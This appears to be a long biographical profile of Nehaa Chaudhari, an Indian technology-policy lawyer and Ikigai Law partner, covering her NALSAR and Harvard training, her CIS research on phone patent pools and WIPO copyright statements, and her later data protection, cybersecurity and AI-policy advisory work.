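# Nehaa Chaudhari: technology-policy lawyer and partner at Ikigai Law

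## Who is Nehaa Chaudhari, and how was she trained?

Nehaa Chaudhari is an Indian lawyer who advises technology companies on regulation and public policy. She works at Ikigai Law, an Indian firm that specialises in technology businesses, and became an equity partner, with a share of the firm and its profits, in June 2020. She worked on intellectual property at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation, then took a master's degree at Harvard Law School before joining the firm in 2017.

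Most of the dates in her career come from one source, Legal60's *Ikigai Law to become equity partnership, promotes Nehaa Chaudhari, Aparajita Srivastava*, which appears to be a copy of a 2020 report by the news site Legally India. It includes a work history with months and job titles. Other pages confirm parts of this history, but none covers all of it.

Two legal directories, which rank lawyers using firms' submissions and client interviews, list her at Ikigai Law but in different cities. Legal 500's *Ikigai Law* lists her in Bengaluru, doing advisory and public policy work for large technology companies, venture capital firms and start-ups. Chambers lists her in New Delhi, advising Indian and foreign technology companies on Indian regulation. The firm has offices in both cities, according to Chambers' *Firm Profile*. An older Legal 500 entry, *Ikigai Law > New Delhi, India > Firm Profile*,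 also listed her in Delhi, so she may have moved to Bengaluru without Chambers updating its entry. The two current entries are undated, so this is a guess. Neither current entry gives her rank in the firm.

### What a technology-policy lawyer does

Technology policy is the work of making laws, rules and government programmes for digital technology, and of advising on or arguing about them. Most commercial lawyers deal with rules that already exist, by writing contracts that comply with them or challenging them in court. Lawyers in a public policy practice start earlier, while a rule is still a draft and a good argument may change it.

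Ikigai Law does both legal and policy work. According to the firm's own press release, *TRA Managing Partner Rastogi Rebrands Tech Law and Policy Practice to 'Ikigai'* (2018), it represented four cryptocurrency exchanges in a 2018 Supreme Court petition against the central bank's ban on banking services for their industry. The release also says its policy team was collecting companies' opinions on a draft data protection law at the same time. In it, the firm's founder, Anirudh Rastogi, describes public policy as "one part law and two part communication".

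Outsiders usually have their say through a public consultation, in which an Indian ministry or regulator publishes a draft or discussion paper and invites written comments. Since 2014 a central government policy has asked ministries to publish draft laws for at least thirty days before sending them to the cabinet, but no statute enforces this, and ministries often skip it. The telecom regulator usually adds a second round, in which participants answer one another's comments, and then holds an open meeting. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) discusses that regulator's recent draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications, released on 30 October 2026.

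India's data protection law is a better example to follow because it has been through every stage and Chaudhari's team worked on it.

In July 2017 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on internet and data policy, appointed an expert committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge. The committee published a discussion paper that November, the month Chaudhari joined the firm, and held public meetings in several cities. In July 2018 it delivered a draft bill, which MeitY put online for comment.

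Companies, industry associations and research groups then submitted comments. At this stage a lawyer goes through the draft clause by clause, asks each client what it would have to change in its business, and turns the answers into objections with alternative wording. Companies can file alone or together. Filing together means no company has to make an unpopular objection alone, but the members have to agree on a text, which tends to weaken it. In September 2018, while the comment period was still open, Ikigai Law announced that Chaudhari and Rastogi's practice was playing an important role in consolidating industry opinion on the draft for submission to the government. The announcement was publicity for the firm's new name and did not include the companies' names or the changes they wanted.

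Other lawyers were doing similar work. *Shahana Chatterji* (2023), a profile by the large firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas of one of its partners, credits her with helping to form industry's position on the data protection legislation. Some lawyers also work for the government. *Shreya Ramann*, a profile from IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, describes a lawyer who helped clients answer consultation papers on e-commerce and personal data and also advised the government on its framework for non-personal data. Ikigai Law also has clients in both industry and government, including Microsoft and MeitY, according to the list it supplied to Chambers.

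The government then revises the draft. The 2018 draft would have made companies keep a copy of personal data on a server in India, a rule that foreign technology companies opposed. The law that Parliament passed in August 2023 has no such general requirement and lets companies send personal data abroad, except to countries that the government restricts. Outsiders cannot tell whether any particular submission brought about that change. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas presents the 2023 bill as the result of the Srikrishna committee and its nationwide consultations. That is a fair account of the bill's origin, but the government introduced a different version in 2019, withdrew it in 2022 after a parliamentary committee had proposed dozens of amendments, and then published a new, much shorter draft for another round of comments.

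Even the finished Act left much of the detail to rules. MeitY published draft rules in January 2025, took comments again, and issued the final version that November, giving companies up to eighteen months to meet most of their duties. The lawyer's job then shifts from persuading officials to helping clients comply. A client needs to know what notice to show its users, which data it may send to a parent company abroad, and whom to tell after a breach. Legal 500 similarly describes Ikigai Law's data protection practice as work on compliance, data transfers and enforcement, and notes Chaudhari's long experience with complex cross-border matters. A lawyer who argued over the drafts knows which versions of a clause the ministry tried and dropped, and can better guess how officials will read the final one.

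### Law school in Hyderabad

Chaudhari studied from 2008 to 2013 at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, one of the national law universities that Indian state governments set up specifically to teach law. She graduated with a B.A. LL.B. (Hons.), a five-year course that students enter straight from school. It combines an arts degree, with subjects such as political science and economics, and the professional law degree that graduates elsewhere take separately over three years. The honours designation reflects extra specialised papers in law. Indian lawyers need the LL.B. to enrol as advocates with a state bar council. Her staff biography at the Centre for Internet & Society confirms that she graduated from NALSAR but does not give the years.

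Her interest in intellectual property, the law of patents, copyright and trademarks, goes back at least to her final year. From May 2012 to May 2013 she was an editor of the *Indian Journal of Intellectual Property Law*, NALSAR's flagship journal in the field. Students run it, as they do most Indian law reviews, and editors ordinarily choose among submissions, correct them and check their citations. A later volume, the eleventh, includes articles on court orders that block pirate websites, on exclusive rights for makers of drugs for rare diseases, and on copyright and artificial intelligence. Many of these are policy questions as much as legal ones, because they concern what the rule should be. Chaudhari was also a teaching assistant at the university from January to April 2013, her last months there.

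She went directly from NALSAR to CIS in New Delhi in May 2013, as a Programme Officer. CIS's biography of her mentions an "abiding interest" in intellectual property, particularly in limitations and exceptions to copyright, which allow some uses of a work without the owner's permission.

Legal60 also lists her as a self-employed lawyer and policy analyst from January 2015 to June 2016, entirely within her years at CIS. An independent source fits this entry. Oxford Human Rights Hub's author page, *Nehaa Chaudhari*, describes her as a "lawyer and policy analyst" in New Delhi with interests in law, regulation, gender, technology and society. Her post for the site is about proposed legislation on assisted reproduction, not patents or copyright, and dates from a time when India had reportedly decided to ban surrogacy for foreigners.

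### Harvard and the Berkman Klein Center

In 2016 Chaudhari moved to the United States for a Master of Laws (LL.M.), a one-year postgraduate degree, at Harvard Law School. She finished it in 2017. Most of Harvard's LL.M. students already have a law degree from another country and many have worked for some years, so the course is more for deepening or redirecting a career than starting one. The evidence for this degree is a little thinner than for NALSAR. Ikigai Law called her a Harvard alumna in its 2018 press release, but only Legal60 gives the name of the degree and the years.

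Alongside her courses, she held two positions at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, Harvard's research centre on the internet and its regulation. The first, from September to December 2016, was a placement in the Cyberlaw Clinic. In a law school clinic, students do legal work for real clients under the supervision of qualified lawyers. This one offers free legal services "at the intersection of technology and social justice", according to Cyberlaw Clinic's *Team*.

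From December 2016 to May 2017 she was a research assistant to Urs Gasser, a Swiss scholar of information law who was then the centre's executive director. Her work history doesn't list her clinic clients or the subject of her research for Gasser, so these months don't establish a specialism. They gave her experience of advising a client and doing research for a scholar, both of which are useful in a policy practice, and she had already done a good deal of research at CIS.

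### Visiting teaching

Chaudhari joined Ikigai Law in November 2017 to lead its public policy work. Her longest job before that was at a non-profit research organisation, and she did most of her university teaching after joining the firm. Legal60's description of her earlier career as mainly "legal academia in India and abroad" is therefore loose.

She was a visiting faculty member at National Law University, Delhi, from February to June 2018. She returned to NALSAR to teach for one month in February 2019, then taught at the Indian Institute of Management in Indore, a business school, from March to May 2019. Her work history does not give the course titles. All three appointments overlap with her post at the firm, which suggests the teaching was short or part-time.

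### Career timeline

The dates below follow the work history in Legal60, which gives October 2019 for Chaudhari's promotion to director, although the Legal60 article gives December 2019. The firm was called TRA Law when she joined. It announced its new name, Ikigai Law, in September 2018, during her first post there, and she continued to lead the public policy team.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| May 2012 – May 2013 | Editor, *Indian Journal of Intellectual Property Law*, NALSAR |
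| January – April 2013 | Teaching assistant, NALSAR |
| May 2013 – December 2016 | Programme Officer, Centre for Internet and Society, New Delhi |
| January 2015 – June 2016 | Self-employed lawyer and policy analyst, New Delhi |
| September – December 2016 | Clinical placement, Cyberlaw Clinic, Harvard |
| December 2016 – May 2017 | Research assistant to Urs Gasser, Berkman Klein Center, Harvard |
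| November 2017 – October 2019 | Public policy lead, TRA Law, later Ikigai Law |
| February – June 2018 | Visiting faculty, National Law University, Delhi |
| February 2019 | Visiting faculty, NALSAR |
| March – May 2019 | Visiting faculty, Indian Institute of Management, Indore |
| October 2019 – June 2020 | Partner/Director (Policy), Ikigai Law |
| From June 2020 | Equity partner (Policy), Ikigai Law |

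## What did she work on at the Centre for Internet and Society?

The Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) studies digital technology and argues for changes to the rules that govern it. Its subjects include intellectual property, privacy, free speech and access for people with disabilities. It is an accredited observer at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, so its staff can attend and speak at WIPO's formal meetings.

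Chaudhari was a Programme Officer at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) until December 2016, though her last months there overlapped with her year at Harvard. Her CIS staff biography describes the job as mainly research on intellectual property and openness, in India and internationally. She also helped write CIS's responses to public consultations and spoke for it at official meetings. Those responses are weaker evidence of her own views than the research published under her name alone, because she wrote them with colleagues and they state CIS's position.

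She kept this post while doing self-employed work in 2015 and 2016. In April 2016, she signed a CIS submission using a CIS email address.

### Cheap phones and patent pools

Much of her research was about cheap mobile phones. According to its *Annual Report 2013-14*, CIS had a grant of about 24 million rupees, then roughly $400,000, from Canada's International Development Research Centre to study how intellectual property affects such devices. The project's purpose was to find policy changes that would protect technologies costing under $100, in India and elsewhere. Chaudhari's part was a case study of a Chinese mobile standard, according to the CIS slide presentation *Pervasive Technologies*.

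A phone has to follow technical standards to connect to a network, and companies own patents on the methods in those standards. Manufacturers cannot design around these patents, called standard essential patents, so they have to pay the owners royalties or infringe.

Many makers of cheap phones seem to have given patent royalties little thought. In *Pervasive Technologies*, a talk on the project's early findings, Chaudhari (2014) described a researcher's visits to six manufacturers in China. The researcher wanted to sell own-brand phones in India, and the manufacturers quoted $47 to $51 a phone for an order of 5,000. Asked about royalties, one mentioned a payment to the chip company Qualcomm, another thought the importer should pay, and others did not know. These were only a few conversations, but they suggest that the quoted prices left out most royalties and that the phones would cost more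 if patent owners began to enforce their rights. Lawsuits over such patents had reached Indian courts in early 2013.

Chaudhari's research paper *Pervasive Technologies: Patent Pools* explains how a patent pool, one possible remedy, usually works. Several companies license their patents to an administrator, which may be one of them or an outside firm. They keep ownership and can still license each patent separately. The administrator offers the whole bundle to any manufacturer on standard terms. The manufacturer reports its sales and pays the administrator, which keeps a fee and divides the rest among the owners by a formula. The administrator can sue a manufacturer that breaks the contract, but it can sue a company that uses the patents without a licence only if it is itself a member of the pool. Otherwise, the owners have to sue.

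The saving can be large. Chaudhari cited an example from Roberto Dini, the founder of Sisvel, which runs patent pools. A manufacturer that licensed 85 video patents singly, at 50 cents each, would pay $42.50 per device, while the pool charged $2.50. Dini had an interest in making pools look cheap, and the comparison assumes a separate fee for every patent, though an owner of many patents will often license them together. Even so, a manufacturer that deals with each owner separately has to negotiate many times, and no owner has much reason to care about the total fee.

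Pools can also harm competition, because they bring rivals together to agree on a price. This does little damage when a manufacturer needs all the patents. But if two patents offer different ways to do the same job, their owners would normally compete, and a pool can end that competition. Chaudhari noted that companies could use pools to divide up markets or drive out competitors who don't join.

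Important patent owners may also stay out of a pool. Sisvel launched a pool for LTE, the main 4G standard, in late 2012 and charged €0.99 per device. Via Licensing launched a second. Patents from Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and Samsung were missing from both, apart from some former Nokia patents that Sisvel had bought. A manufacturer could therefore pay both pools and still need licences from the largest companies.

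Owners also disagree about what their patents are worth. Chaudhari compared two counts of LTE patents from 2011. In one, LG owned 23% and InterDigital, an American patent-licensing company, owned 9%. In the other, by ZTE, a Chinese manufacturer with its own LTE patents, LG owned 6% and two InterDigital companies owned a combined 24%. If a pool divided its income by these shares, LG would receive nearly four times as much under the first count as under the second.

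The gap arises partly because people disagree about which patents are essential to the standard. Even an accurate count would not show what the patents are worth, since one may cover a basic function and another a minor detail. Chaudhari added that a patent's value also depends on market conditions, limits on its transfer and licences its owner has already exchanged with other companies.

She found similar confusion in her case study of TD-SCDMA, a Chinese 3G standard. China had developed it to rely less on foreign technology, but one source put the Chinese share of its core patents at about 7% and another at 30%. Sources also disagreed about whether a patent pool existed. She argued that a manufacturer cannot pay royalties properly until it knows who owns which patents, and suggested that a clearly organised pool might help.

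She concluded that voluntary patent pools can lower the cost of licensing and still reward inventors, but that they have serious shortcomings and "the imposition of patent pools would be a fallacious approach".

CIS argued for something close to that in June 2013, in a letter asking the education minister for a pool of phone patents based on compulsory licences, by which a government lets others use a patent without the owner's consent, for a fee. Chaudhari is named as the letter's author. CIS posted her paper the next month, on 3 July, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Publications*. She may have changed her mind, since the paper's footnotes show that she consulted its sources in December 2012, before she joined CIS. Or the letter may give the organisation's view, since CIS attaches a notice to the paper that its contents are the author's own.

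### The 2016 submission on phone patents

In March 2016, India's Department of Industrial Policy and Promotion (DIPP), then in charge of intellectual property policy, published a discussion paper on standard essential patents. Owners of these patents usually promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and DIPP asked thirteen questions about what that should mean in practice. Anubha Sinha, Chaudhari and Rohini Lakshané answered all of them that April in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Comments on the Department of Industrial Policy and Promotion Discussion Paper*, which gave more detail on the earlier proposal for a compulsory pool.

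They asked the government to set up a pool of critical mobile technologies and impose a compulsory licence with a 5% royalty. The figure came from the early 1990s, when India capped royalties to foreign companies in priority industries at 5% on domestic sales and 8% on exports. India lifted the cap in 2009.

They mainly argued that small manufacturers have no practical way to avoid infringement. CIS had identified nearly 300 technical standards that apply to phones sold in India, and nearly 4,000 patents. Searching all of them would cost too much, and even a thorough search would leave disputes over which patents were valid and essential. Large companies elsewhere often settle such disputes by trading licences. Many Indian phone makers had no patents to trade, so a large patent owner could have much more bargaining power over them.

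This is a good case for some kind of intervention, but it does not deal with the problems in Chaudhari's earlier paper. A fixed royalty limits what manufacturers pay without settling how the owners should divide the money. The submission cited David Goodman and Robert Myers's finding that only 21% of the patents declared essential to 3G were essential. Sinha, Chaudhari and Lakshané recommended that outside laboratories and experts test such claims, which would help but take time and money. They did not specify whether the 5% applied to the price of the phone or of a component.

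They believed the scheme was consistent with TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, but gave no detailed legal argument for it either. TRIPS allows compulsory licences but generally requires governments to consider each one on its merits, which would be hard to do for a single licence covering many patents.

They argued that ordinary royalties should be a percentage of the price of the smallest component that uses the patent, not of the whole phone. They cited an estimate that a 4G chip cost up to $20 in a $400 phone. At those prices, a 1% royalty would be up to 20 cents if based on the chip and $4 if based on the phone. An American court had rejected this approach, reasoning that pricing a patent by the chip is like valuing a book by its paper and ink. The CIS authors replied that a phone is more like a book with many authors, and one of them should not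 collect a share of everyone's work. The reply is fair, but a lower base does not guarantee a lower royalty, because the patent owner can ask for a higher percentage.

Several other recommendations were more modest:

- Courts should be slower to grant injunctions, which stop a company from selling its phones, particularly when the company is willing to take a licence.
- The patent office should enforce the rule that owners report every year on how they use their patents in India. CIS had looked for the reports on nearly 4,400 patents and found many missing or incomplete.
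- Indian standards bodies should make their members promise not to seek injunctions, and should set out what happens if an owner refuses to license.

The authors advised against changing the law yet. In March 2016 the Delhi High Court had held that India's competition regulator could investigate Ericsson over its patent licensing, and they thought it sensible to see how the courts developed the point. They called the ruling a good beginning but not the final word. A larger bench of the same court reversed it in 2023. The compulsory pool was never created.

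### Comments on the national intellectual property policy

Chaudhari also worked on CIS's response to a much broader consultation. In November 2014, DIPP asked for suggestions for a National Intellectual Property Rights Policy, which would guide future laws and programmes. Pranesh Prakash, Chaudhari, Sinha and an intern, Amulya P., contributed to the response, which is in CIS's *National IPR Policy Series*.

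They started from the view that intellectual property rights are temporary monopolies, which the law should grant only as far as they serve the public. For example, they argued that a twenty-year patent on software makes little sense because copyright already protects it and the industry's technology changes every two to five years. They wanted the government to keep using compulsory licences, consider patent pools and bring back royalty caps in some sectors.

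On copyright, they asked for wider exceptions for education and libraries, and for open access to taxpayer-funded research. They objected to prison terms for non-commercial copying and opposed trade agreements that would commit India to more protection than TRIPS requires.

The IPR Think Tank, a six-member committee, then wrote a draft *National IPR Policy* (2014), which DIPP opened for comment at the end of December. Chaudhari, Prakash and Sinha responded for CIS, with help from an intern, Varnika Chawla. They focused on the draft's central assumption, that more intellectual property leads to more innovation.

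They noted that American patents rose from 59,715 in 1983 to 244,341 in 2010, while productivity growth slowed from 1.2% a year in the 1970s to below 1% in the 2000s. This comparison proves little because so many other things affect productivity. They had stronger evidence from the economist Heidi Williams, who found that intellectual property on human gene sequences reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. But she studied restrictions that a company had placed on its data by contract, not patents, so her result does not apply directly to patent law.

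The CIS authors sometimes wrote as if research had shown that patents harm innovation. Elsewhere they more accurately called the evidence limited and inconclusive. That weaker claim was enough for their argument, because a government planning a national campaign for intellectual property ought to have good evidence that it works.

They also opposed utility models, a cheaper and quicker form of protection for small inventions. They feared a rush of poor-quality rights and pointed to Australia, where a similar system had protected a wheel as a "circular transportation facilitation device". They also worried that publicly funded laboratories would neglect useful research if the government pushed them to produce patents. They again proposed a government-supported patent pool for phones, but this time did not mention a compulsory licence.

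That year, Chaudhari also reviewed and edited *Comparison of National IPR Strategy September 2012, National IPR Strategy July 2014* (Purushothama, 2015), which compares the draft with the government's earlier plans.

The Government of India adopted its *National Intellectual Property Rights Policy* on 12 May 2016 and largely kept the approach that CIS had criticised. The policy treats intellectual property as a "marketable financial asset and economic tool". Its first objective is to teach the public about the benefits of intellectual property, and its second is to stimulate the creation of more rights. CIS had wanted publicly funded research bodies to do neutral research instead of promotion, but the final policy gives them a role, along with private companies, in campaigns about the value of intellectual property.

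Some of the language was closer to what CIS wanted. The policy promises balanced laws and better access to healthcare, and commits India to the Doha Declaration, which supports countries' freedom to protect public health under TRIPS. But the draft had contained similar promises, so CIS cannot take much credit for them. In a response CIS published, Sinha complained that these commitments came with no new concrete steps, while the plans for publicity and commercialisation were detailed. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *India Releases New Intellectual Property Policy, Reactions Building* (2016), early reactions elsewhere were that the policy gave in to international pressure while trying to keep a national focus.

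The government later moved further from CIS's position. In a foreword to the 2020 reprint of the Government of India's *National IPR Policy*, the commerce minister Piyush Goyal listed India's decision to join WIPO's two internet copyright treaties as an achievement. In 2014 CIS had called India's legal protection for rights management information, the data that identifies a work and its owner, unnecessary because no treaty required it, but these two treaties do require it. Another foreword cites a 78% rise in patent grants as a sign of success, although CIS had warned against measuring innovation by the number of patents.

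### Copyright and open access

In 2013 Chaudhari wrote three units on intellectual property for a UNESCO course that teaches researchers about open access, according to the Centre for Internet and Society. She wrote them for a project of the Commonwealth Educational Media Centre for Asia, and they came out in 2015. Varun Baliga and Anirudh Sridhar helped research and write the first unit, and Samantha Cassar helped with the second.

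The first unit introduces patents, trademarks and copyright. The second explains what copyright consists of, where it came from and which international conventions govern it. The third, "Alternative to a Strict Copyright Regime", covers licences that let authors share their work, mainly the six standard Creative Commons licences. An author who chooses one keeps the copyright but gives everyone permission in advance to reuse the work on certain conditions, such as naming the author. This matters for open access because a paper can be free to read online while copyright still prevents people from translating or republishing it. UNESCO released the module under a Creative Commons licence.

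She worked on international copyright rules at WIPO. Between December 2013 and December 2014, she delivered at least five statements on two subjects for CIS at WIPO's copyright committee in Geneva.

One of the things she worked on was a proposed agreement on copyright exceptions for libraries and archives. Chaudhari (2013) argued that national laws differ too much for libraries to exchange material across borders, and that poorer countries in particular needed a common standard. The United States preferred to leave exceptions to national law. In reply, Chaudhari (2014) pointed to problems with digital collections. For example, publishers' technical locks can stop a library from converting a file to a new format, even if the law would allow it to preserve the work. The idea of an agreement had a recent precedent, since WIPO members had agreed on international exceptions for visually impaired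 readers in June 2013.

The other subject was a proposed treaty to protect broadcasters from signal theft. According to the Centre for Internet and Society, Chaudhari raised its concerns at a government meeting in New Delhi in November 2013. Her main point was that the treaty should cover the signal and not the programme it carries. In *CIS Statement at 27th SCCR on the WIPO Proposed Treaty*, Chaudhari (2014) objected to draft rights over recordings of a broadcast. These rights would let a broadcaster control copies made from its broadcast of a film even if the film's copyright had expired. The committee's chair called her statement very clear and promised to take account of it.

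That July, in *Statement on the Proposed Treaty for the Protection of Broadcasting Organizations*, Chaudhari (2014) questioned whether broadcasters needed the treaty at all. The committee's latest study of signal theft was four years old and had not considered the effects on everyone involved. She also said it was illogical to protect a signal that lasts milliseconds for 20 or 50 years. This argument holds only if the treaty should cover just the signal, since long terms make sense for recordings. She suggested that an existing treaty, the Rome Convention, might be sufficient, though it too protects broadcasts for at least 20 years.

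Her last statement of the year, in *29th Session of the WIPO SCCR* (Chaudhari, 2014), opposed a separate right to stop people from decrypting broadcasts. She argued that if a pirate encrypted and retransmitted a stolen signal, such a right could make it unlawful to decrypt that signal without the pirate's permission. WIPO's members adopted neither the broadcasting treaty nor an agreement on libraries while she was at CIS.

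## How did she become a partner at Ikigai Law, and what does she advise on?

When Chaudhari joined the firm in November 2017, it was still called TRA Law. It had opened in 2012, according to Law.asia, a legal publisher with a directory of firms. Its founder and managing partner, Anirudh Rastogi, had built it around young technology companies. Early clients included Koinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Udacity, an online education company, according to the business magazine siliconindia (2018).

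Companies like these often sell something that no existing rule clearly covers. In its Chambers entry, the firm mentions work on prepaid cards for teenagers, alcohol delivery during the pandemic and illustrated contracts for gig workers at the delivery company Swiggy. A client with a new product needs to know what the law allows now and what a regulator will do once it notices the product. A policy team helps with the second question. Ikigai Law says it was the first law firm to have such a team just for technology. The claim comes from directory entries the firm wrote itself and is hard to check, because larger firms also had lawyers doing this work.

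### From policy lead to equity partner

Chaudhari became director of public policy in late 2019. She became an equity partner in June 2020, two years and seven months after joining the firm and three years after finishing at Harvard.

Until then Rastogi had been the only equity partner, according to Legal60. A sole equity partner owns the firm and keeps all its profit, while everyone else works for pay, however senior. A second equity partner takes a share of the profit. In most partnerships she also puts in capital, bears part of any loss and votes on large decisions, such as who becomes a partner next.

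Rastogi said at the time that the firm was finishing a "lockstep structure" for the new partnership. In a lockstep, each partner holds points that rise with seniority, and the firm divides profit in proportion to those points. If a senior partner held 30 points and a new one held 10, they would divide a profit of 40 million rupees into 30 million and 10 million. The main alternative is to pay partners according to the fees they bring in. Lockstep gives partners less reason to keep clients to themselves, which helps when a company that came for policy advice later needs a contract. But a partner who brings in far more than the others may resent it. The firm did not publish its points scale or Chaudhari's share.

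In the same round of promotions, Aparajita Srivastava, who led the firm's regulatory work, became a salaried partner, with the title but no share of the profits. Srivastava had graduated three years before Chaudhari but had joined the firm only in 2019. The firm said Chaudhari would work on expanding its digital policy practice in India and abroad. The firm then had three partners and 20 fee earners. By the 2025 edition of Chambers' Asia-Pacific guide, it had five partners and more than 40 lawyers.

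### Her present role

It is unclear whether Chaudhari still leads the policy practice. An older edition of Legal 500 named her as its head, and her speaker biography for a January 2025 conference of ITechLaw, an international association of technology lawyers, called her head of the firm's "tech advisory and public policy practice". The biography is in a document titled *2026 International India Conference Agenda*, but judging by the weekdays, this is the 2025 programme.

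The current Legal 500 entry is vaguer, listing her focus as advisory and public policy work without naming a head for either. It describes another lawyer, Rutuja Pol, who is now also a partner, as a specialist in government affairs and policy. Ikigai Law's February newsletter, *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026), calls Chaudhari "our Partner" and gives no other title.

Chaudhari may head the combined practice from Bengaluru while Pol, who works in New Delhi, deals with the ministries there. Or Pol may have taken over the policy half since January 2025. The first seems a little more likely because no change has been announced, but firms don't always announce such changes.

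Chaudhari is probably based in Bengaluru. Her byline on *A comparison of cybersecurity regulations*, which she wrote with her colleagues Vijayant Singh and Anand Krishnan, already placed her there. The article came out after April 2022 and apparently before August 2023, since it leaves out the data protection law that Parliament passed that month. Chambers lists her in New Delhi, but that listing is probably out of date, because it repeats a sentence word for word from an older Chambers profile.

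### Advice to technology companies

The advisory half of the practice deals with rules already in force. A social media company may ask when it has to remove a post or give the government a user's data. An online marketplace with foreign investors may ask whether it can own the goods it sells.

The policy half deals with rules that may change. According to the firm's entry in Chambers, the policy team helps clients respond to drafts. It also publishes reports and holds events before a ministry has proposed anything, to try to influence the first draft.

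Chaudhari used to cover more subjects. The older Legal 500 edition also named her one of three heads of the firm's data protection and financial regulation practices, and recommended her to technology start-ups in aviation, where the firm advises drone and satellite companies. An aviation client praised her for watching both the industry and the regulator. With three partners, the firm probably had to put each of them in charge of several subjects. Srivastava now heads the financial technology practice, and another partner, Sreenidhi Srinivasan, leads the data practice.

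The firm's clients include companies and the governments that regulate them. It lists Microsoft, Swiggy, the payments company Razorpay and the cryptocurrency exchange CoinDCX, along with MeitY, the states of Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh, and the British High Commission. It says it has advised the Indian government on satellite communications, drones, online gaming and cybersecurity, including international negotiations during India's G20 presidency.

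This can help both kinds of client, because officials hear how a rule would work in a business and companies get advice from people who know how officials think. The risk is that a firm could help a ministry write a rule while other clients are paying it to change the same rule. The Bar Council of India's rules stop an advocate from advising one side of a dispute and then acting for the other, but a public consultation doesn't have sides in that sense. India has no public register of lobbying, so outsiders cannot check which client the firm advised on which rule. There is no evidence that it has acted for both sides on the same rule, and the client lists do not link Chaudhari to any particular government client.

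### Data protection across borders

Legal 500 lists Chaudhari as a "leading partner" in data protection, a label for partners it considers among the strongest in their field. Srinivasan, however, heads the practice.

The cross-border work she is noted for is difficult because two countries' laws can apply to the same data. If a German company sends its payroll to a contractor in Bengaluru, for example, European law lets the data leave only if it stays well protected. Companies usually promise this protection in a standard contract. In July 2020, the European Union's highest court ruled in Schrems II that the contract may not be enough. The company must also consider whether authorities in the receiving country could get at the data in ways that European law would not accept. The ruling made Indian surveillance law a commercial problem for India's outsourcing industry. Ikigai Law helped NASSCOM,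 the industry's main association, examine how the ruling would affect data transfers between Europe and India.

Legal 500 does not say who at the firm did that work, but it includes client comments about Chaudhari. One client hired her team to advise on personal data and India's draft framework for non-personal data, and to provide training on European and Indian rules. Another said she raised points that people tend to overlook but that could be fatal to a business.

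At the January 2025 conference she moderated a panel on privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a product from the start. The panellists included privacy specialists from Air India, Infosys and LTIMindtree, and a lawyer from Timelex. MeitY had published its draft data protection rules that month, so companies like these were working out what they would have to change.

### Cybersecurity

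The cybersecurity article, her most detailed published work on current practice, is the Indian part of a comparison that also covers China, Indonesia and Taiwan. India has no single cybersecurity law, so Chaudhari and colleagues compile duties from the Information Technology Act of 2000, the rules under it and the orders of several regulators.

The most demanding duty is to report attacks to CERT-In, the government's Computer Emergency Response Team. Rules from 2013 required organisations to do this within a reasonable time, but in April 2022 CERT-In changed the limit to six hours. European law gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Six hours after discovering an attack, a company may not know what the intruder took or whether the intruder has gone, so it needs to decide in advance who will write the report and who can approve it.

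The 2022 order contains other duties as well:

- Companies must set their clocks by government time servers. This helps investigators put events on different companies' machines in the right order.
- They must keep security logs, the records of activity on their systems, in India, where CERT-In can get them more easily.
- They must store additional information about customers. This was a particular problem for virtual private networks, which sell privacy, and several large ones removed their servers from India.

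Industry regulators add their own deadlines. When the article came out, banks had two to six hours to report an incident to their regulator, and insurers had 48 hours. Insurers also had to report incidents such as ransomware to CERT-In within six hours. For online platforms, reporting was also one of the conditions for keeping their legal protection from liability for what users post.

Other rules are about prevention. Companies that hold sensitive personal data must have reasonable security, for which the rules cite the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. A government-approved independent auditor must check their security at least once a year and after any major upgrade. The government can also declare a computer system "protected" if its failure would seriously harm national security, the economy, public health or safety. The operator, such as a bank or power company, must then take specific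 extra measures.

The government's cybersecurity structure is complex. CERT-In comes under MeitY and the cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry. The body for critical infrastructure comes under the National Security Adviser, and a national coordinator works from the Prime Minister's Office.

The article is a guide for companies, and Chaudhari, Singh and Krishnan argue for little in it. They do not say whether six hours is a sensible limit. At the time, Law.asia also ran a piece on experts who doubted that the order was valid and wanted it changed. The three may have held back because a country summary has little room for opinion, but the article is quite unlike Chaudhari's work at CIS.

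Some of it is now out of date. A new criminal code replaced the Indian Penal Code in 2024, and the data protection law adds duties to secure personal data and report breaches, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026 Comparisons* (2026) explains. The authors also expected the government to overhaul the Information Technology Act, but the 2026 guide still describes the replacement, the Digital India Act, as a proposal.

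### Artificial intelligence

Chaudhari does not seem to have published an article or given an interview on AI regulation under her own name. Her clearest personal connection to the subject is co-chairing ITechLaw's India conference in January 2026 with Jyotsna Jayaram of the law firm Trilegal and Hemant Krishna of Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. The co-chairs plan the programme with a committee, according to ITechLaw's *2026 International India Conference Committee*.

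Much of ITechLaw's programme that year was about AI, with sessions on whether countries' AI rules were converging, how to turn safety principles into product decisions, how to use AI in regulated industries, and whether AI companies should pay for the copyrighted work they train on. The last topic is close to her earlier research on copyright. She and the other organisers probably chose topics they thought technology lawyers needed to discuss, but her own opinions can't be inferred from the programme. Ikigai Law was one of the conference's sponsors.

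The firm has done a good deal of AI work. Chambers credits it with advising Peak XV Partners, a venture capital firm, on how AI regulation in South East Asia would affect its investments. Such an investor wants to know whether a start-up will need official approval or expensive product changes in the countries where it plans to sell. Chaudhari may have been involved, since she regularly works with venture capital firms, but Chambers does not name the lawyers.

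In March 2024 the firm brought together 20 founders, investors, company lawyers and policy advisers in Bengaluru. MeitY had just told companies to get its permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or not fully tested. The participants agreed that this was a knee-jerk response, according to Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024), and some questioned its legal basis. Many preferred rules based on how much harm a system could do. Founders complained that the data protection law already imposed costs, such as employing a data protection officer, on companies unlikely to harm anyone. They disagreed about whether the industry should regulate itself. About a week later MeitY revised its advisory and exempted start-ups. The account does not attribute any of these views to Chaudhari, but it shows that the firm was willing to publish sharp criticism of a ministry it now lists as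 a client.

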